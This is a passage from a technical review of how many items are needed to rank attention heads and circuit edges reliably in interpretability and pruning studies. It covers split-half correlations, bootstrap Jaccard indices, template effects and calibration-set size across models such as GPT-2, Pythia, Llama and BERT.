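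When Saha Roy copied the outputs of this shared set of top 40 heads into another patient's record, they restored 0.86 of the model's preference for a first letter, 0.79 for a later character, and 0.85 for the character that separates a code from a similar one mentioned earlier. Random sets of 40 restored at most 0.04, and the shared set beat them on every trace tested. A trace's own top 40 restored at most 0.04 more than the shared set, so choosing heads separately for each record would gain almost nothing, though the most important heads may still differ a little between records.

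The experiment ranked and tested the heads on the same traces, which favours the chosen heads, though each trace contributes only about 1% of the ranking. The number of independent items is closer to 100 than to 2,064, because decisions within one trace concern the same patient and follow from the same reasoning.

### The same documents can be enough for one ranking and too few for another

Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, split their documents into two halves, scored every head on each half, and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. They call an effect reliable if the correlation is at least 0.6, attenuated between 0.3 and 0.6, and unresolvable below 0.3. A weak correlation between an unresolvable effect and some other property of the heads doesn't show that the two are unrelated.

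At each token, an attention head computes a value vector, which holds the information that other tokens can collect from it. Basavaraj and Kumar removed only the part of a head's output that pointed along the head's own value vector at that token, and measured the change in the model's loss, which is higher when the model predicts the next token badly. Removing this part has a smaller effect than fully ablating the head. They used 64 documents of 128 tokens in each half of the data, or about 8,000 tokens per half.

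The third column of this table gives their results for GPT-2 and two of EleutherAI's Pythia models. The values in the last two columns come from the Spearman-Brown formula, which is only approximate for rank correlations.

| Model | Heads | Correlation, 64 documents per half | Predicted for 128 documents | Documents predicted for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 0.795 | 0.89 | 150 |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 0.419 | 0.59 | 800 |
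| Pythia-410M | 384 | 0.531 | 0.69 | 510 |

GPT-2 and Pythia-160M have the same number of heads, yet Pythia-160M needs about five times as many documents for the same reliability. Basavaraj and Kumar class both Pythia models as attenuated from the half-sample correlations. With scores averaged over all 128 documents, Pythia-410M would probably count as reliable and Pythia-160M would fall just short. A model's class under the 0.6 and 0.3 thresholds therefore depends on the number of documents and means little unless that number is reported.

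A correlation from a single split is uncertain. With 144 heads, a correlation near 0.42 has a standard error of roughly 0.07, so another set of documents could plausibly have given anything from 0.28 to 0.56. Averaging over many random splits, as Kadlec and colleagues did with psychological tests, would remove the part of this uncertainty that comes from how the documents are split.

Basavaraj and Kumar also ranked the heads by how closely each head's output points in the direction of its own value vector. The rankings from the same two halves correlated at 0.99 or higher in all three models. So 64 documents were ample for this ranking, although in the Pythia models they were too few to rank heads by their effect on the loss.

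Noise in the measured effects also affects any comparison with them. In Pythia-160M, the correlation between the geometric property and the measured effect was only 0.149. Dividing this by 0.645, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, gives an adjusted correlation of 0.231. Basavaraj and Kumar treat the adjusted figure as a diagnostic, not an estimate of the true correlation, partly because the reliabilities apply to half the documents, while the raw correlation uses all of them.

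### How much an edge's effect varies between items

Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of exact edge effects in GPT-2 small was about half the mean on two tasks. In one, the model has to complete "John gave a drink to" with the right name. In the other, Greater-Than, it has to continue a sentence with a year later than the one in the prompt. When they used attribution patching instead of exact effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Attribution patching generally reduced both, but it reduced the mean more.

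These ratios can be turned into numbers of items. Suppose two edges differ in their true effects by a fraction δ of the larger one, and each has a standard deviation of c times that larger effect. If their noise is independent, the difference has a standard deviation of √2 · c times the effect, and the pair formula becomes

n = 2(z · c / δ)²

For a 5% chance of misordering the two edges, this gives:

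| Gap between the edges | Items if c = 0.5 (exact) | Items if c = 1 (attribution patching) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 22 | 87 |
| 10% | 135 | 540 |
| 5% | 540 | 2,160 |
| 1% | 13,500 | 54,000 |

Attribution patching needs at least four times as many items here, because c is at least twice as large. It may still take less compute, because it scores all the edges at once. However, the extra items won't correct its recurring errors.

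Ranking edges measured on the same items may also take fewer items than the table suggests. The effects of two edges on the same path through the model, for example, probably rise and fall together. A correlation of 0.5 between two edges' effects would halve every number in the table.

### Circuits from resampled data

Méloux and colleagues next asked how this variation affects the circuit that a researcher ends up with. They used a form of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the original and corrupted inputs, which reduces the error from relying on a single point. For each combination of model and task, they drew 100 bootstrap datasets, repeated the whole search on each, and compared the circuits in pairs. They also repeated the search on new datasets from the same kind of source. These are the mean Jaccard indices:

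| Task | Model | Bootstrap samples | New datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Names | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Names | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 |

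The two Llama models come from Meta, and the Instruct version was trained further to follow instructions. In the verb agreement task, the model must match a verb to a singular or plural noun.

The averages are 0.561 for bootstrap samples and 0.790 for new datasets. Both include a perfect score for GPT-2 small on verb agreement, a task where the same type of search found a circuit with just one edge in Méloux and colleagues' comparison of search settings. Without that case, the averages fall to 0.50 and 0.76.

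Bootstrap samples agree much less than new datasets, which is surprising. If both had the same number of items, the two kinds of comparison would be about equally noisy. Bootstrap samples might even agree slightly more, because they all lack whatever the original dataset happened to leave out. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But they don't report how many items the datasets contained. If the new datasets were larger, size alone could explain the difference.

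The data probably differed in other ways too. Méloux and colleagues also measured circuit error, the share of items on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model. For Llama-3.2-1B on the names task, circuit error was 66% with bootstrap samples and 15% with new datasets. They take the higher error as a sign that circuits generalise poorly to small variations in the data. But the same type of circuit had an error of 65% when they compared search settings on fixed data, without resampling. The bootstrap therefore can't have caused the high error. The original and new datasets probably posed different problems for the model, so it is better to read the two columns of the table separately.

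Agreement under the bootstrap is still low enough to be a concern. In the comparison of settings, the Llama-3.2-1B circuit for the names task had only seven edges. If resampled circuits were the same size, a Jaccard index of 0.39 would mean that two of them typically share about four of their seven edges.

Changing the method can alter a circuit even more than resampling the items does. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Greater-Than, the circuits found before and after a change of two settings had a Jaccard index of 0.086, compared with 0.33 under bootstrap resampling. The change was from summing effects over items to taking their median, and from average to corrupted replacement outputs.

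### Split halves for edges in larger models

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for the edges that language models use when they grade text from 1 to 5. Each item was a pair of equal-length prompts that call for different ratings. They scored edges with a version of attribution patching that also follows connections between different tokens.

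To test how stable the top 100 edges were, they split the pairs at random into two halves, ranked the edges on each half, and repeated this ten times. They used between 145 and 189 pairs per task, the same number for every model, so each ranking used between 72 and 95 pairs. The table gives the mean Jaccard index as a percentage. Random sets of edges scored below 7%.

| Model | Grammar | Entailment | Sentence similarity | Preference | Yelp reviews |
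|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.6 | 61.7 | 75.2 | 43.5 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.4 | – | 77.1 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 | 43.3 | 77.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 34.9 | 64.8 | 77.2 | 25.6 | 22.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 33.6 | 30.7 | 58.9 | 28.7 | 34.3 |

The highest and lowest figures are both in the Yelp column. With the same number of reviews for each model, the rankings from two halves of the reviews shared roughly 87 of the top 100 edges in Qwen2.5-14B and 37 in Gemma-3-12B, so no single number of items could be right for both models.

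Méloux and colleagues found less stable circuits in the Llama models than in the much smaller GPT-2 small and concluded that reliable circuits are harder to find in more capable models. The results in the table support this only in part. Gemma-3-27B had far lower agreement than Gemma-3-12B on entailment but higher agreement on Yelp reviews, and which of the two Qwen models had higher agreement also depended on the task. Among the heads that Basavaraj and Kumar tested, those in the larger Pythia model were more reliable.

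Feldhus and colleagues suggest that the figures for Gemma-3-27B are low because the model has several equivalent pathways and different halves of the data lead to different ones, rather than because of instability. This is plausible, but near-ties between edges would produce the same low figures in a comparison at one sample size. A more direct test would compare how much of the model's behavior the circuit from each half restores on the same items.

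Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the chosen edges are enough to reproduce the model's behavior. For Gemma-3-12B, the overlap on preferences and Yelp reviews was at least three times chance. But when Feldhus and colleagues restored up to 200 of the top edges in a corrupted run, they recovered almost none of the model's rating signal on those two tasks.

### How agreement grows with the number of items

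When Feldhus and colleagues used all 500 available pairs instead of 145 for Gemma-3-12B on Yelp reviews, the overlap (Jaccard index) rose from 22.4% to 46.5%. This means the top 100 edges from each half have roughly 37 in common when the halves contain about 72 pairs, and roughly 63 when they contain 250.

This is about the improvement we should expect. An edge is likely to move in or out of the top 100 only if its true score is within about one noise width of the cutoff. If scores are evenly spread near the cutoff, the number of such edges is proportional to the noise, which shrinks with the square root of the number of items. Quadrupling the items should therefore halve the turnover. Going from 72 to 250 pairs should reduce it from 63 edges to about 34, and the observed figure was 37.

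By the same rule, reaching a Jaccard index of 0.8 for this model and task would take about 2,700 pairs per ranking, though this is a rough extrapolation from two points. The rule also fails if there is a clear gap in scores at the cutoff, because turnover would drop much faster, or if many edges are exactly tied there, because turnover would never reach zero.

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026), the only study to trace a longer curve, searched for the edges that vision transformers use to recognise a class of object, such as a church or a golf ball. Each item was a photograph paired with a copy in which software had replaced the object with filled-in background. The search replaced each edge's signal in turn with the one from the altered copy, and deleted the edge if the score for the right class barely changed.

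Żukowska and colleagues ran this search with 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 images, 20 times per class at each size. The mean Jaccard index between circuits for the same class rose with each increase in the number of images. With 128 images, the index was typically between 0.6 and 0.8, so two circuits for the same class shared about 75% to 89% of their edges. Across classes, 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of runs.

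Like Feldhus and colleagues, Żukowska and colleagues attribute the imperfect overlap to redundancy, where several partly different circuits can produce the same behaviour. The rising curve suggests that sampling noise also contributes, because extra images would not help choose between perfectly interchangeable edges.

The search method also adds some variation. It deletes edges one at a time, and each deletion changes the measured importance of the edges that follow. Żukowska and colleagues note that small early differences can therefore compound. A search that scores all edges before sorting them avoids this problem but misses interactions between edges.

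### Why heads look steadier than edges

Comparing heads with edges across studies is difficult because the studies of edges report Jaccard indices, whereas Basavaraj and Kumar report correlations. Feldhus and colleagues provide a comparison within one experiment. For Gemma-3-27B on the grammar task, circuits from two halves of the data had a Jaccard index of 33.6% for edges and 65.4% for the attention heads and MLP blocks that those edges connect. On sentence similarity, the figures were 58.9% and 66.5%.

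Part of the difference comes from how heads and edges are counted. A head stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does, so two circuits can use the same heads but share few edges. There are also far fewer heads and MLP blocks than edges, so random sets of heads and blocks overlap more than random sets of edges. Heads are not always stable either, with a correlation of 0.42 for Pythia-160M.

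GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 32,491 edges, but the larger number of comparisons alone increases the number of items needed by a factor of only about 1.8. Separating the top 20 edges from the rest with the same 5% limit on errors requires a z of about 5.25 under the union bound, compared with 3.96 for the top ten heads. In practice, most edges never come close to the top. When Méloux and colleagues produced 330 circuits for Greater-Than with many settings and samples, only 464 edges appeared in any of them.

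A more important reason is that each edge carries only part of its head's effect, so the gaps between edges are smaller than the gaps between heads. An average head in GPT-2 small has about 205 outgoing edges, since later heads can read its output separately through their queries, keys or values. Adding the edges together also cancels some of the noise. If a head's effect were the sum of ten equal edges with independent noise, its ratio of standard deviation to mean would be 1/√10, or about a third, of that for a single edge. Edges from the same head probably vary together to some extent, which would reduce this advantage. In the image models, Żukowska and colleagues found that edges from attention heads were much less stable than other types, and most edges from heads appeared in fewer than half the runs.

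How researchers estimate effects also contributes to the variation. The language-model studies select edges by attribution patching, an approximation that at least doubled the relative noise on GPT-2 small. Basavaraj and Kumar intervened on each head directly, and Saha Roy ablated the leading candidates exactly. But approximation can't explain all of the variation, because Żukowska and colleagues replaced the signal on each edge directly and their circuits still varied.

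Circuits also depend on a sharp cutoff, so a tiny change in score can move an edge out of the circuit while hardly changing a rank correlation. If the cutoff is a fixed score instead of a fixed number of edges, the circuits can differ in size, which lowers the highest Jaccard index they can reach. If a circuit of 20 edges lies within one of 30, their index is only 0.67.

### How much agreement is enough

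Méloux and colleagues propose calling a circuit stable only if the mean Jaccard index across at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. They call this standard tentative and leave the proper threshold for the field to discuss. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share 89% of their edges.

Few published circuits would pass. Only the verb agreement circuit in GPT-2 small does so in Méloux and colleagues' bootstrap results. None of the 22 model and task combinations in Feldhus and colleagues' table reaches 80%, although those figures are for rankings on half the data. If turnover is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, six of the 22 would pass with rankings on the full data, four of them on sentence similarity.

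The standard is stricter for small circuits than for large ones. Replacing one edge in a circuit of seven lowers the index to 0.75, so such a circuit could pass only if most of its resampled versions were identical. A circuit of 20 edges still scores 0.82 with two replaced, and a circuit of 100 can pass with 11 replaced. Researchers should therefore report the number of edges along with the index.

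A bootstrap index above 0.8 can also overstate stability, since near-tied edges appear more stable in resamples of one dataset than they would on new items. An index below 0.8 may be harmless if the edges that change have almost no effect. The index counts every edge equally, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted version might reveal a stable core of edges, alongside others that appear in only some resamples.

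## How the choice of items changes the ranking

Repeating a ranking on new items of the same kind shows how much of it is due to sampling noise, but not whether another kind of item, such as a differently worded question, would change which components rank highest. In two studies from 2026, changing the kind of item altered the selected components far more than drawing new items did, but in a third study it made little difference.

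### Visual heads in Qwen3-VL-8B

In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) ranked the attention heads of Qwen3-VL-8B, an Alibaba model that answers questions about images. They scored each head by how much of its attention fell on the part of the image that a question referred to. This score doesn't measure the effect of ablating the head, but researchers use both measures to pick out the heads that matter.

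Each item was a strip of six pictures. 400 strips used comic panels, and another 400 used photographs. The question either gave a position, such as the third panel from the left, or named an object to find, such as a truck. Kadir and Sonntag also varied whether they measured attention at the last token of the prompt, the question tokens, or the answer tokens.

They then split the strips at random into halves of 200, ranked the heads on each half, and repeated this 200 times. The table shows how many heads two rankings had in common in their top 100.

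| What differs between the rankings | Median shared | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random half | – | 96.2 to 99.3 |
| Comics or photographs | 83.8 | 78.5 to 90.5 |
| Type of question | 54.6 | 35.2 to 78.8 |
| Tokens where attention is measured | 48.6 | 35.8 to 79.1 |

One hundred heads are about 9% of the model's total, so two random lists would share about nine.

Sampling noise replaced at most four heads, while using a new collection of pictures typically replaced 16 and using a new type of question typically replaced 45. If turnover from noise shrinks with the square root of the number of items, doubling the number of strips would reduce the four to about three and leave the other two figures almost unchanged. By the same rule, noise alone would replace 16 heads only if there were just a handful of strips.

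Changing the type of question altered the top 100 heads more when Kadir and Sonntag measured attention at the last token of the prompt than at the tokens of the question itself. The two types of question had only 35 to 37 of those heads in common at the last token, compared with 73 to 79 at the question tokens.

Kadir and Sonntag tested whether the different lists of heads affected the model's answers differently. They stopped the chosen heads from attending to the image and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell on new multiple-choice questions, subtracting any fall on images that didn't show the answer. With attention measured at the question tokens, blocking the heads found with "find the object" questions lowered the probability by 0.116 if they came from comics and by 0.126 if they came from photographs. Replacing the pictures therefore changed about 15 heads on the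 list but hardly changed its total effect. Blocking the heads found with questions about position lowered the probability by only about 0.04, so changing the type of question changed both the list and its effect. With attention measured at the last token, all four lists had effects within 0.01 of zero, even though each ranking was highly repeatable.

### Resampling within one template

Researchers often generate items for language models from templates, which are sentences with slots for names, nouns or other words. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) separated the variation within a template from the variation between templates. They used the names, Greater-Than and verb agreement tasks on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B.

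For the variation within a template, they started with about 10,000 items per task, drew four subsets of 1,000 without replacement, and searched for a circuit on each. Four circuits give six pairs to compare. They did this with two scoring methods. The first was EAP-IG, the form of attribution patching that Méloux and colleagues had found to be unstable under resampling. It moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps and scores an edge as

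EAP-IG score = (total movement of the edge's signal) × (average gradient over the steps)

This gives every step the same weight, even if the signal hardly moves in some steps and moves a lot in others. Wu and colleagues' own method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the movement in that step:

CEAP score = sum over steps of (movement in the step × gradient in the step)

Wu and colleagues prove that EAP-IG can put edges in the wrong order even in a very simple network. In an example based on their proof, the output is the sum of two edges' contributions, and the input moves in three steps. The first edge's signal moves by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1. It changes the output by 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, which is its CEAP score. EAP-IG instead multiplies the signal's total movement, 5/3, by the average gradient, 2/3, which gives about 1.11. The second edge's signal moves by 1 in each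 step with a constant gradient of 1/3, so it changes the output by 1, and both methods score it correctly. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first edge above the second, although the second changes the output more.

Across models, tasks and templates, the four CEAP circuits overlapped at least as much as the four EAP-IG circuits, and often more. Part of the instability in earlier results therefore came from the scoring method, and researchers can reduce it by switching to CEAP, without adding items or much computation. But the CEAP circuits were not consistently better at reproducing the full model's behaviour.

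### Circuits from different templates

Wu and colleagues then used CEAP to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 verb agreement items from many templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges between groups. Single-item circuits are noisy, but noise would have reduced the overlap within groups too.

The templates pose somewhat different problems. After "The book from the shops", the verb must agree with the first noun, and the model has to ignore the nearer one. After "The books the teacher", the verb must agree with the last noun. This difference may explain part of the split, though Wu and colleagues also found that circuits depended on the template in the names and Greater-Than tasks, and in Pythia-160M.

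They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because nobody can test every possible wording. For a ranking, a more immediate consequence is that the scores depend on the mixture of templates. If half the items come from each group, the top edges will include some from both. If 90% come from one group, its edges will dominate, and more items in the same proportions won't change that. (Pruning studies face the same choice when they pick the text on which to score components.)

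The overlap between templates is sometimes well above zero. Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis on small models trained on Python code, with circuits of about 5% of all edges. When the task was to close a quotation with the matching mark, circuits from different templates had a mean Jaccard index of 0.37 in an ordinary model and 0.31 in a comparable one trained to have few nonzero weights. For circuits of equal size, these values mean that roughly half the edges were shared, about ten times as many as random circuits would share.

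Wu and colleagues tested whether a circuit found on one item works on another, using two verb agreement items whose circuits had 712 and 754 edges and shared about 164. On the second item, the full model gave the right verb form 0.12 more probability than the wrong one, and the item's own circuit gave it 0.07 more. The first item's circuit gave it 0.22 less. Wu and colleagues interpret this as the circuit pushing the model in the opposite direction from the intended one. However, they don't report the full model's probabilities on the corrupted prompt, where the wrong form becomes the right one. If the full model already favored that form by more than 0.22 there, the first item's circuit pushed in the intended direction but not far enough.

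Rankings of heads can miss changes that show up in rankings of edges. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compares two versions of the names task in GPT-2 small that differ only in which name comes first. One name mover head has the same general role in the circuits for both versions but receives very different input signals. In other cases, different heads carry nearly the same signal in the two versions, so a ranking of heads would exaggerate the difference between them.

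### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that two circuits can differ in many edges and still carry out the same computation. In their copying task, the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C again, and should predict D. They kept the form of the task fixed and varied how common the words were in the model's training data.

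The study had five conditions, four using words from a single frequency band and one mixing words in their natural proportions. For each condition, it searched for a circuit three times in each of five Pythia models, using 1,050 new sequences each time, which produced 75 circuits. The search deleted edges one at a time, as Żukowska and colleagues' search did. The table shows the mean Jaccard index between circuits and how often a circuit alone gave the right answer on new items.

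| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Accuracy, own band | Accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

Most of the variation in the circuits here appears even when the kind of item stays the same. Changing the band lowers the overlap by only 0.01 to 0.03, though the drop is statistically reliable in all five models.

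Makou and colleagues also tested the edges that the search selected in only one of the five conditions. Adding them to the edges common to all five raised the accuracy of Pythia-1.4B's circuits by 76 points on the band where the search found them and by 73 points on the others, while adding random edges raised it by about 1 point. If these edges had performed a computation specific to one band, they should have helped much less on the others. In the four larger models, the edges selected in at least three of the five conditions did almost as well as full circuits.

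A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components. Their method detected the difference in both the circuits and their performance. On a verb agreement task, they also found that circuits for common and rare words differed but worked on each other's items. They estimate that the smallest advantage their main test could reliably detect for a circuit on its own band was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points.

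The choice of items still mattered in their results, however. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with the two rarer bands of words were 92% accurate on the more common words, while circuits found with the more common bands were only 72% accurate on the rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size, since the search kept more edges for rare words. Even so, a researcher who used only common words would have selected a circuit that loses about 20 points of accuracy on rare ones.

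Near-zero overlap therefore doesn't prove Wu and colleagues' claim that the model uses different mechanisms for different templates. The model might contain two equally good routes, with the wording influencing which one the search finds. But Makou and colleagues' explanation doesn't transfer easily to templates either. In their data, circuits from the same kind of item differ almost as much as circuits from different kinds, as we would expect if the search chose among interchangeable edges more or less at random. In Wu and colleagues' data, circuits agree within a group of templates and disagree between groups. Settling the question would require testing the circuits from each group on many items from the other. Wu and colleagues report only one such pair of items, and Makou and colleagues never varied the template within a task.

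Components selected on one kind of item can also matter on a very different kind. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) selects four heads in OLMoE, an open language model, using artificial sequences with repeated patterns. Ablating them on ordinary web text, at places where a pattern repeats, reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as ablating random heads from the same layers. A ranking on web text might still have put other heads first.

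Attention heads may be more sensitive to the kind of item than MLP blocks. Li and Subramani compared circuits for different tasks and found that the components shared by two tasks were mostly MLP blocks, while heads were mainly specific to one task. In Makou and colleagues' circuits, 75% to 93% of the edges found in only one condition involved attention.

### How many independent items a set of templates is worth

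Items from the same template aren't independent, so each additional one brings less new information. Suppose a researcher draws n items in groups of m, one group per template, and the effects of two items from the same template have a correlation of ρ. Each item is then correlated with m − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The effective sample size, or the number of independent items that would give the same precision, is

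n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If 1,000 items come from 10 templates, with a correlation of 0.1 between items from the same template, the effective number of items is 1,000/(1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 92. The table shows how this number changes when the 1,000 items come from fewer or more templates.

| Templates | Items per template | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 92 |
| 100 | 10 | 526 |
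| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

With a correlation of 0.1 between items from the same template, even an unlimited number of items from 10 templates would be only as informative as 10/0.1 = 100 independent items. Ranking heads A and B from the earlier example with a 5% chance of misordering takes about 400 independent items, so 10 templates would not be enough. With 100 templates, about 600 items in total would be enough.

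When ranking two components, ρ is the correlation between items from the same template in d(j), the difference between the two components' effects. It uses the difference because a template that raises both effects equally doesn't change their order. ρ can vary between pairs, and could be far above 0.1 if two edges belong to circuits for different groups of templates. At ρ = 0.5, 1,000 items from 10 templates would provide only about as much information as 20 independent items.

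The formula treats the templates as a random sample of all the wordings the researcher cares about. If the researcher cares only about those 10 templates, the differences between them are part of what the ranking should measure, and the 1,000 items are at least as informative as 1,000 independent items.

An ordinary split-half test can't detect this problem because both halves contain the same 10 templates and share their peculiarities. The rankings from the two halves can agree closely and still differ from the ranking on an eleventh template. Putting five templates in one half and five in the other better tests whether the ranking holds for new wordings, though the result is imprecise with so few templates.

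### Random, stratified and chosen subsets

A random subset of the full test set contains each kind of item in roughly the right proportion. A stratified subset draws a set number of items from each kind. If the kinds are equally common and the proportions match the full test set, stratifying removes the variance due to differences between kinds, which is a fraction ρ of the total. If the correlation ρ is 0.1, stratifying therefore reduces the number of items needed by only about 10%.

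Stratifying helps much more when a component matters only on a rare kind of item. In the earlier example of heavy tails, head A lowered log-probability by 3 on 1% of items and head B lowered it by 0.02 on every item, so a small random subset could easily miss the items that A affects. If the researcher can recognise those items beforehand, 10 of them and 90 others are enough to rank A first. The researcher must average each kind separately and weight the averages by 0.01 and 0.99, which gives the correct scores of 0.03 for A and 0.02 for B. Without the weights, A would score 0.30.

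Knowing which kinds of items to separate is difficult. Wu and colleagues found their two groups only after computing circuits, and a researcher who had stratified by subject matter could have missed them. A small pilot with a few items from each template can show whether the effects differ between templates.

Researchers choose other subsets to shorten benchmarks, looking for a small set of items that ranks whole models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark. Items that every model answers correctly add little to such a set because they don't separate one model from another. But those items can separate heads within a single model, because ablating one head may make the model answer them incorrectly while ablating another may not.

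Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 600 are answered correctly by all models, 300 by only some, and 100 by none. In the model under study, ablating head A makes the model fail 60 of the 600 easy items and no others, while ablating head B makes it fail 30 of the 300. On the full benchmark, ablating A lowers accuracy by 6 points and ablating B lowers it by 3. A subset of 100 items drawn only from the 300 would rank models well but reverse the order of the two heads, because ablating A would not change accuracy on it and ablating B would lower accuracy by about 10 points.

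### Keeping only items the model gets right

Researchers who want to know how a model succeeds at a task often discard the items it gets wrong. This also removes items on which an ablation can't lower accuracy. But an ablation can also correct wrong answers, so discarding those items changes the scores.

Suppose, as before, that the intact model is 83% accurate and that ablating head B turns 3% of items from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, so B's effect is 2 points. Ablating another head, C, turns 4% of items from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, so its effect is zero. If the researcher keeps only the items that the intact model gets right, the items that ablation corrects are excluded. B's score becomes 3/83, or 3.6 points, and C's becomes 4/83, or 4.8 points. C now ranks above B, and using more items would only make the wrong order more certain. Heads that harm the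 model on balance can rise in the ranking in the same way.

Filtering also changes the mix of items. If two templates supply 500 items each and the model correctly answers 90% of the first template's items and 30% of the second's, the filtered set contains 450 items from the first and 150 from the second. The harder template's share falls from half to a quarter.

The discarded items can also contain information about the components. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for heads whose output, when translated into words, describes the task. For a question about a capital city, such a head might produce "cities". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found that an average of 73% of these heads were common to prompts that gave an instruction and prompts that gave examples.

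That comparison used only prompts that the model answered correctly. Yang and colleagues found that when the model failed, fewer of these heads were active and their outputs were weaker. Strengthening the heads' outputs corrected some of the wrong answers, so the heads were at least part of the reason for the failures. The 73% therefore applies only to correct answers, and a ranking on all items could differ.

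A researcher can keep the failures by scoring components with log-probability or logit difference instead of accuracy.

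## Evidence from pruning with small calibration sets

Pruning makes a model smaller by removing the components that matter least, so it depends on a ranking. Researchers score the components on a calibration set, often a few dozen or a few hundred items, and then test the smaller model on a full benchmark. Removing different sets of heads can produce equally good models, so the smaller model's performance may hardly depend on the calibration set even when the ranking does.

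### A gradient score for attention heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, pruned heads from a translation model with 288 heads and from BERT, a Google language model with 144. They multiplied each head's output by a variable ξ, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the head is removed, and scored head h by how strongly the loss responds to that variable:

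importance(h) = average over items of |∂loss / ∂ξ(h)|

This is attribution patching with zeros as the replacement output and the signs dropped before averaging, which Michel and colleagues found crucial.

Dropping the signs of the effects can reduce the number of items needed. Suppose a head's effects on individual items follow a normal curve centred on zero. Its signed score on any sample is then only noise. The absolute effects average 0.80 standard deviations and vary by 0.60, so with 32 items the standard error is about 13% of the score. That is small enough to distinguish the head from one that scores twice as high, but not from one that scores 10% higher. The ranking then measures the size of a head's effects, regardless of whether the head helps or harms.

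For the translation model, Michel and colleagues estimated the scores on news test sets from 2009 to 2012 and tested the pruned model on the 2013 set. For BERT, they used the training data or a subset of it. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without a noticeable loss, and up to 60% on one other task.

Ranking heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone worked less well. The translation model's encoder, which reads the source sentence, has 96 self-attention heads. Only eight of them significantly changed translation quality when removed individually, and in four of those cases quality improved. At the 1% significance level used, about one head in 96 would pass by chance. Most of these heads therefore could not be ranked reliably using this test set.

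### Calibration sets of 1 to 1,024 items

In *Entropy Meets Importance*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2025) pruned BERT on eight language tasks, using calibration sets of 1, 16, 32, 64, 128, 512 and 1,024 items. They compared the gradient score with their own score, HIES, which combines the gradient score with a measure of how widely a head spreads its attention. For each task and share of heads removed, they report a single average and standard deviation across all the set sizes. The table gives the gradient score's results on the five tasks they measured by accuracy.

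| Task | 10% of heads removed | 30% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 84.1 ± 0.0 | 82.4 ± 0.0 | 78.9 ± 0.6 |
| RTE (the same question, smaller dataset) | 72.4 ± 0.4 | 71.2 ± 1.1 | 65.5 ± 1.1 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 90.5 ± 0.1 | 88.3 ± 0.6 | 80.5 ± 3.0 |
| QQP (are two questions equivalent?) | 90.7 ± 0.1 | 90.1 ± 0.2 | 84.8 ± 0.7 |
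| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 91.8 ± 0.1 | 90.8 ± 0.5 | 85.8 ± 2.3 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that accuracy improves little beyond a modest number of items, and they use 32 by default. The pooled figures support this when few heads are removed, but they can't show where accuracy levels off. On QNLI with half the heads removed, a standard deviation of 3.0 could mean that six calibration set sizes gave the same accuracy and the seventh, perhaps the one-item set, gave about 8 points less. With 10% removed, the same pattern would mean a gap of only about a quarter of a point.

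The zeros for MNLI imply that every size gave the same accuracy, but it would be surprising if one item and 1,024 items had led to the removal of exactly the same heads.

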